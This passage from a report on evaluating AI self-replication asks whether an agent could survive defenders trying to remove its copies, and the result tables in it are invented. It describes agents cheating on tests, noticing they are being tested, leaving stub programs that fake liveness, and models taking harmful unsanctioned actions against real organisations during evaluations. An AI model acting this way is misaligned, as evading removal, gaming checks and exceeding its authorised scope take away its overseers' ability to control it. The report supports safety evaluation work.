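- The **high** defender uses the same AI model, but receives its alert on day 1. It can read all three companies' logs, close accounts, cancel keys and stop up to ten legitimate jobs.

The tester does 20 runs with each defender, 10 with no defender, and another 20 in which the fixed-rule replicator faces the medium defender. The results below are invented and use the measures and confidence limits from the last section.

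| Defender | Lineages alive on day 14 | Plausible survival rate | Median lifetime | Legitimate jobs stopped per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 17 of 20 | 62% to 97% | More than 14 days | 0 |
| Medium | 6 of 20 | 12% to 54% | 8 days | 3 |
| High | 0 of 20 | Up to 14% | 3 days | 9 |

All ten undefended lineages were still alive on day 14, so the defenders, not poor upkeep, caused the losses in the table. The tester can conclude that the agent usually survives a provider that only checks bills and complaints. The tester can also conclude that the high defender removes the agent within 14 days at least 86% of the time while interrupting less than 5% of legitimate jobs. These results don't show that the agent cannot survive a determined defender, since one lineage in ten might still survive.

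The agent survived the medium defender in six of 20 runs, and the replicator survived in one of 20. This gap may not be due to the agent's intelligence, because if the two were equally robust, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 9% of the time. If the agent had survived eight runs, that figure would be about 2%, which would be much more convincing. The tester also can't tell why the high defender did better than the medium one, because the high defender had an earlier alert, more logs and more powers. Another 20 runs that change only the alert date would begin to separate these causes.

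Other patterns would allow different conclusions.

| Survivors out of 20 (low, medium, high) | What the tester may conclude |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | Even the low defender is usually enough, provided that undefended lineages last 14 days |
| 20, 20, 20 | The agent survives each of these defenders at least 86% of the time; how strong a defender would have to be is unknown |
| 16, 15, 0 | An AI defender that sees one company adds little; something that only the high defender has makes the difference |
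| 5, 15, 2 | The medium defender did worse than a simple script, so the tester should look for a fault before drawing any conclusion |

### Signs of a bad test

A defender may win every run by disabling the systems it is supposed to protect. On the 30-machine network in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, the defenders that kept the attacker from capturing any flags did so by making every server unreachable, which would also have shut out customers. A survival test needs simulated customers whose work fails when the servers are unreachable, and a limit on disruption that ends the defender's run if exceeded.

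A defence can also look perfect when the attacker would have failed anyway. When alias2-mini defended the two organisations, it put its firewall rules on its own machine instead of the ones under attack. The attacker still made no progress, mainly because the network already had strong passwords and limits on repeated login attempts. Scoring can also credit a defender for failures it didn't cause. On the 30-machine network, the attacker missed ten flags even without a defender, but the researchers' success measure counted those ten in the defender's favour, so a defender that changed nothing scored 33%. Comparing each defender's results with the undefended runs avoids this.

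If the agent wins every run, the tester should check that the defender was still working. While defending the single company, alias2-mini accidentally locked itself out after four hours and could do nothing for the rest of the exercise. Surviving a defender that has disabled itself should not count in the agent's favor, although real defenders make such mistakes too. The tester should report how many runs this happened in, and the survival rate with and without those runs.

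An agent that recognises it is being tested may hold back, or it may take risks it would avoid if it had something to lose. Realistic material makes the agent less likely to recognise the test, as it did in the shutdown tests by Biyani and colleagues. The tester should also search the transcripts for remarks about being in a test, and report those runs separately instead of discarding them.

Agents sometimes earn a score without doing what the test is meant to measure. In one of Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' practice exercises, the attacker appeared to capture 19 of 27 flags, but it had looked up published solutions, and the researchers could confirm only 14. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI found cheating in every model it examined. In a survival test, an agent might leave behind a small program that answers the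 tester's signal after the last real copy is gone. At each check, the tester should therefore ask a new question that only a working model could answer, and use the gateway's records to confirm that the model answered it.

Human help can also spoil a result in less visible ways. During long sessions, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' agents sometimes paused to wait for instructions, and an operator typed "continue". This is harmless in a test of hacking skill, but an agent that waits for a prompt has failed to run unattended. In a survival test, operators should not prompt a stopped agent, and should count the copy as dead if it can no longer restart itself.

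## Why tests with a defender are rarely run

No developer or outside evaluator appears to have published a test in 2026 in which a defender searches a whole network for an agent's copies and removes them. The closest is the Shanghai laboratory's scenario with persistent termination threats, which builds on its earlier test with a script that shrank a single deployment. Testers have several reasons for leaving the defender out. Some are good reasons not to run such a test on the open internet, but few apply to a closed network.

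### What testers published instead

Even tests without a defender have become scarce. AISI last published RepliBench results in December 2025, reporting that several of the abilities behind replication were improving, "but only in controlled, simplified environments". Those results covered the five best models of the third quarter of 2025, so they are now more than a year old. In spring 2026, the *Self-proliferation* page of TakeOverBench, an independent tracker, listed RepliBench as not updated for 13 months. The newest model with a score on that page is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025.

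Between January and late October 2026, AISI published about 40 blog posts, and none of their titles or summaries mentions RepliBench or self-replication. Several cover related subjects, such as escaping from sandboxes, attacking company networks and sabotaging safety research. AISI may still run RepliBench privately, since evaluators don't publish everything they do.

AISI's work on cyberattacks is slowly moving towards live defenders. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) described practice networks with defensive tools in February 2025. Fourteen months later, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* still listed networks with active defenders as future work, needed because undefended ones would soon be too easy to show differences between the strongest models. The new networks are meant for testing whether an agent can break in, but a tester could also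 use them to measure how long an agent lasts once inside.

A company may also have run a survival test and kept the result to itself. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks, allows it to remove information from its public risk reports if someone could use it to cause harm. Details of how an agent survived a security team's attempts to shut it down would qualify. Since July 2026, the policy has required Anthropic to disclose that it has redacted something, but only at a high level, so readers might never learn that the missing passage described such a test.

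### Why replication lost priority

In November 2024, METR decided not to prioritise a capability threshold for rogue replication, the threat it had just described in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has to add safeguards. METR judged that other dangerous abilities mattered more or would arrive first. This is a sensible way to choose thresholds, because if a developer already has to guard a model's weights closely due to the model's skill at AI research, a second threshold that requires the same protection adds little.

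It is a weaker reason not to measure survival, because the safeguards might fail and someone would then have to remove the copies. METR's priorities also changed. By late 2025, METR was planning industry-wide assessments of the risk of losing control of AI, and its early 2026 judgement depended on whether a rogue deployment could survive a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR therefore now needs an estimate of what a survival test measures.

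Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, included a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), and a model that reached it would have triggered stricter safeguards. In October 2024, the company replaced the threshold with a "checkpoint" that leads only to further evaluation and faster preparation of safeguards. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called this a downgrade and complained that Anthropic hadn't explained it. In the policy's list of changes, however, Anthropic briefly explains that it adopted the threshold to have something in place while it learned more about the threats, and later concluded that the abilities it first had in mind didn't require the stricter safeguards.

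The version in force since July 2026 has no threshold for replication. Its four thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons (at two levels), misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Anthropic adds that AI is developing too fast for it to specify in advance which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. The change didn't eliminate a test with a defender, because Anthropic's old definition of ARA already assumed that nobody was trying to stop the model.

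A survival test would still fit the current policy. Under the threshold for misaligned AI, a developer should argue that its systems won't commit sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of a later catastrophe. Anthropic takes "irreversible" to mean, in general, that nobody notices the sabotage. But damage can also be irreversible if people notice a rogue deployment but can't end it, and only a test with a defender would show how likely that is.

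OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025, when it split the single "model autonomy" category in its earlier framework into three. Self-improvement became a tracked category, which brings regular tests and required safeguards. Long-range autonomy and ARA became research categories, because OpenAI thought its account of how they would lead to severe harm was too immature.

OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria. The route to harm must be plausible, the ability must be measurable, the outcome must be severe, the risk must involve something people couldn't already do with older tools, and the harm must be either immediate or impossible to stop once it has begun. OpenAI doesn't specify which of these ARA fails. A survival test would help with at least two of them, because it would measure the ability and show whether defenders can still stop the harm. Without such a test, OpenAI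 could go on treating ARA as too poorly understood to track, and so have little reason to pay for the test.

OpenAI also defines ARA to cover only severe harm that a model causes without using abilities from the tracked categories, one of which is cybersecurity. An agent that spread by breaking into servers, as Palisade's agents did, would fall largely under cybersecurity, where the thresholds concern attacks and not how long a copy lasts afterwards. So survival could fall outside both categories.

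The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, strongly disliked the change and cited RepliBench, published the same month, as evidence that models were already close to autonomous replication. RepliBench couldn't show that models were close to surviving a shutdown attempt, but it was good evidence that the subject deserved regular testing, and later results have supported that view.

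The top tier for loss of control in OpenAI's 2026 governance framework now includes a model that can "acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures", an ability that nobody could test without a defender. OpenAI calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, and it gives this ability only as an example. The same tier describes a model that outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects. An agent might learn to survive a cloud provider's attempts to shut it down well before it reaches that level, so a company that waited for the tier's other abilities to appear could test survival too late.

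### Tests that reached real people and companies

A more immediate reason for caution is that agents in ordinary hacking tests have already affected outsiders. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during evaluations, and it encouraged other laboratories to search their own records. A fourth incident came to light in August.

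All four incidents happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. According to Anthropic, Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a set-up error had left the connection open. The incidents involved four models and seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of activity. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed.

Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. It found no sign that the models were pursuing goals beyond the exercise or coordinating with other agents. However, it first said that the models had simply believed they were in a simulation, then withdrew that explanation and concluded that they had tended to dismiss evidence that the targets were real. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, and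 two newer models did so about 30% of the time. A tester therefore can't count on an agent to stop when it notices that the isolation has failed.

AISI's incident had a different cause, because AISI had allowed internet access on purpose. AISI reports that agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one hacking challenge. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol took the other two. AISI's investigation found that no harm resulted, partly because a volunteer maintainer of one targeted project refused to accept an agent's code. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the models in both organisations' tests were intentionally running without their usual cyber safeguards. Testers remove these safeguards to measure a model's full ability, and they would probably have to do the same for a survival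 test.

AISI's figures are a reason not to run a survival test online. If each run had the same 8% chance of affecting outsiders, the sample protocol of 60 runs would have a 99% chance of affecting them at least once. That calculation assumes the runs are independent, but AISI's weren't, because most of the actions came from one agent. The real chance would depend on the model and the task, but it could easily be too high to accept.

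An escape from a survival test could also do more damage than these did. When AISI stopped its runs, the agents stopped too. An agent in a survival test is told to keep a copy running despite attempts to remove it, so if the isolation failed, stopping the run might not stop the agent. The dummy weights and the gateway described in the previous section are precautions against this.

The same exercise also becomes riskier as models improve. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence in August that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach OpenAI's highest cybersecurity threshold, and gave this as one reason to strengthen containment. AISI admitted that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk and hadn't revisited that judgement quickly enough. A tester who reuses last year's safety plan for a survival test could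 make the same mistake.

### Unauthorised access and terms of service

Laws such as the UK's Computer Misuse Act and the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act make it a crime to enter a computer without authorisation. A court can't try an agent, but it might try the people who told the agent to spread. In 2022, the US Justice Department instructed its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research, which is work done to find security flaws, with care to avoid harm. A survival test on strangers' machines would be hard to defend on those grounds, because its purpose is to learn about the agent rather than a security flaw, and it leaves unwanted copies running on those machines.

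An agent can violate a contract without breaking into anything. Cloud providers and other online services generally forbid customers to register under false names or run harmful software, and an agent trying to get a second account might do both. GitHub, a website where programmers share code, confirmed that some of the agents' activity in AISI's test had broken its terms of service. A tester can ask a provider for written permission, as in the drills described earlier. But one provider can't consent on behalf of its competitors or its own customers, whose machines and data its staff might have to search to find the agent.

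None of this applies when the tester owns every machine and every customer is fictional, but the developer's terms still restrict what the model may do. An independent tester who tells a commercial model to resist removal could therefore lose access mid-trial. AISI avoids this because the developers have agreed to let it switch off their filters as a trusted partner.

### The price of a defence that lasts for weeks

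The earlier estimate of $7,200 per run covered five people for three working days. A serious attempt to remove an agent might continue day and night for two weeks. Keeping five people on duty throughout would take 1,680 working hours, or about $100,000 at $60 an hour. Twenty such runs would cost about $2 million.

A $2 million test would take up much more of some testers' budgets than others'. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the US government's testing body will receive about $10 million this year, so one such test would use a fifth of its budget. The same test would use less than half a percent of the £360 million (about $480 million) in government backing that AISI has had. For AISI or a large AI company, money is probably less of an obstacle than finding skilled defenders who can leave their usual work for months.

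The agent's computing is another expense. AISI found that standard evaluations understate what agents can do because they limit each agent's computing. A survival test with a tight limit might therefore count an agent as removed when it had only run out of computing budget. AISI has also released optstop, a tool that stops an evaluation once its estimates are precise or stable enough. A tester could likewise avoid paying for 20 human-defended runs when the first eight have settled the question, as long as the stopping rule is fixed beforehand.

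Cost is a good reason to use human teams sparingly, but it doesn't explain why tests with AI defenders are missing. Even if a careful AI defender cost 100 times as much as the $1.31 one in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, it would cost less than $3,000 for 20 runs.

### Whether the test would teach evasion

A survival test produces a record of what an agent tried, what the defender missed and what finally worked. If that record ended up in the training data of a later model, it could help that model develop the ability the test was meant to measure. The record could also help criminals keep their software running longer.

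Preparing the agent carries a similar risk. OpenAI aims to test models with the best available scaffolds, and it suggests further training for models whose weights it plans to release, because other people could also train them further. For a survival test, this would mean training a model to outlast defenders, and the tester would then have to guard the more dangerous weights.

A tester can avoid most of this by giving the agent instructions but no extra training. The result would then be a lower limit on what the model could do after training, and OpenAI already treats any single round of testing as a lower limit. The agent's failure to survive would be weaker evidence that the model can't do so, especially for open models, but that seems a reasonable tradeoff for not training a model to be especially good at surviving.

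Publishing is harder to get right. Anthropic released the full transcript of the Mythos 5 incident so others could build on its analysis, but a transcript of an agent outlasting a security team would be more useful to attackers. The tester could publish survival rates, removal times and the disruption caused, and give the methods only to the defenders who need to fix the gaps. Outsiders would then have to trust the published numbers, so at least one independent reviewer should be able to read everything.

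### Testing with the developer's permission

An outside evaluator can't test a company's best models, or its security team, unless the company agrees. OpenAI commits to outside evaluation of a model's tracked abilities if it decides a release needs deeper testing and suitable testers are "available and feasible". ARA isn't a tracked category, so this commitment doesn't cover it. Anthropic requires an outside review only if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one, or if a model has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research and the public report leaves out important information. The reviewers comment on a document and don't run their own trials.

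Companies have sometimes agreed to much more. For its investigation of the four incidents, METR has wide access to Anthropic's transcripts, and employees are allowed to share confidential information with it. The agreement lasts eight weeks unless both sides agree to extend it. That would be enough time for the 60-run protocol, which takes only a few days to run, but probably not for building the network as well. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic set requirements that outside partners must meet before they run its unreleased models without cyber safeguards. These are sensible, but they make it harder for a small group to take part.

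A survival test would require more of a developer than these investigations do. The developer's security staff would have to act as the defender and might lose in front of outsiders, whereas a company that declines the test does not have to explain anything.

For a first test, an evaluator can avoid this dependence by using an open model. AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap may be different for survival skills, but an evaluator could still develop the method on an open model and then offer the finished version to developers. Testing an open model can't show how well a particular company would defend its own systems.

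### What a closed network changes

| Obstacle | What a closed network changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reaches outsiders | Takes away the route, if the isolation holds | Set-up errors like those behind Anthropic's incidents |
| Unauthorised access and providers' terms | Removes them, since the tester owns every machine | The terms of the model's developer |
| Cost | Allows compressed time and many scripted or AI-defended runs | Building the network and paying skilled people |
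| Teaching evasion | Keeps the agent's methods away from real systems | The transcripts, and any extra training |
| Access to closed models and company staff | Nothing | The developer's consent |
| Low priority in company frameworks | Nothing | A developer or government has to decide that the answer matters |

An agent on a closed network may also recognise the network and behave differently. AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform and took steps to hide the agent's location from it. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and worked out a timeline of some of AISI's research.

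### Whether to run the test at all

The case against the test is that it would create a serious hazard to answer a question that may not matter. A tester would deliberately tell a capable agent to resist removal, even though two of the most experienced testing organisations have failed to keep agents away from real targets. If the defender removed the agent, the finding could be out of date within months. If the agent survived, the developer would be told to guard its weights, monitor its agents and repair its shutdown tools, all of which it should be doing anyway. And if METR is right that authorities couldn't practically shut down many hidden clusters, the money would be better spent on preventing the first escape.

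The case for the test is that people already rely on defenders being able to shut down a rogue agent, though nobody has tested whether they could. METR's judgement that companies could shut down a rogue deployment rests on the agents' weaknesses, which are shrinking. As more agents pass the easy replication tests, developers will no longer be able to argue that their models can't copy themselves and will have to argue that somebody could remove the copies. Without a test, the first evidence for or against that claim would come from a real emergency.

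The case against running trials mostly overlooks that they also test the defender. In AISI's incident, the agents' unsanctioned activity began on 25 July and the alert came on 28 July, but AISI stopped every run within about an hour of discovering what had happened. If a developer learned from a trial that it was slow to notice an agent but quick to remove one, it would know to spend its money on detection, which it wouldn't learn from general advice to improve security.

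On the open internet, the case against running these tests is stronger. They would endanger outsiders and be hard to defend legally, and drills with a harmless stand-in can measure how quickly providers respond. On a closed network with dummy weights, most of the hazard disappears, and the main remaining objection is that the result wouldn't change anything. A developer can answer that objection by committing, before the first run, to act on the result. For example, it might commit to cutting off its agents' access to the computers that hold its real weights if more than one lineage in ten outlasts its security team for a week, and to keeping them cut off until a repeat test goes better.
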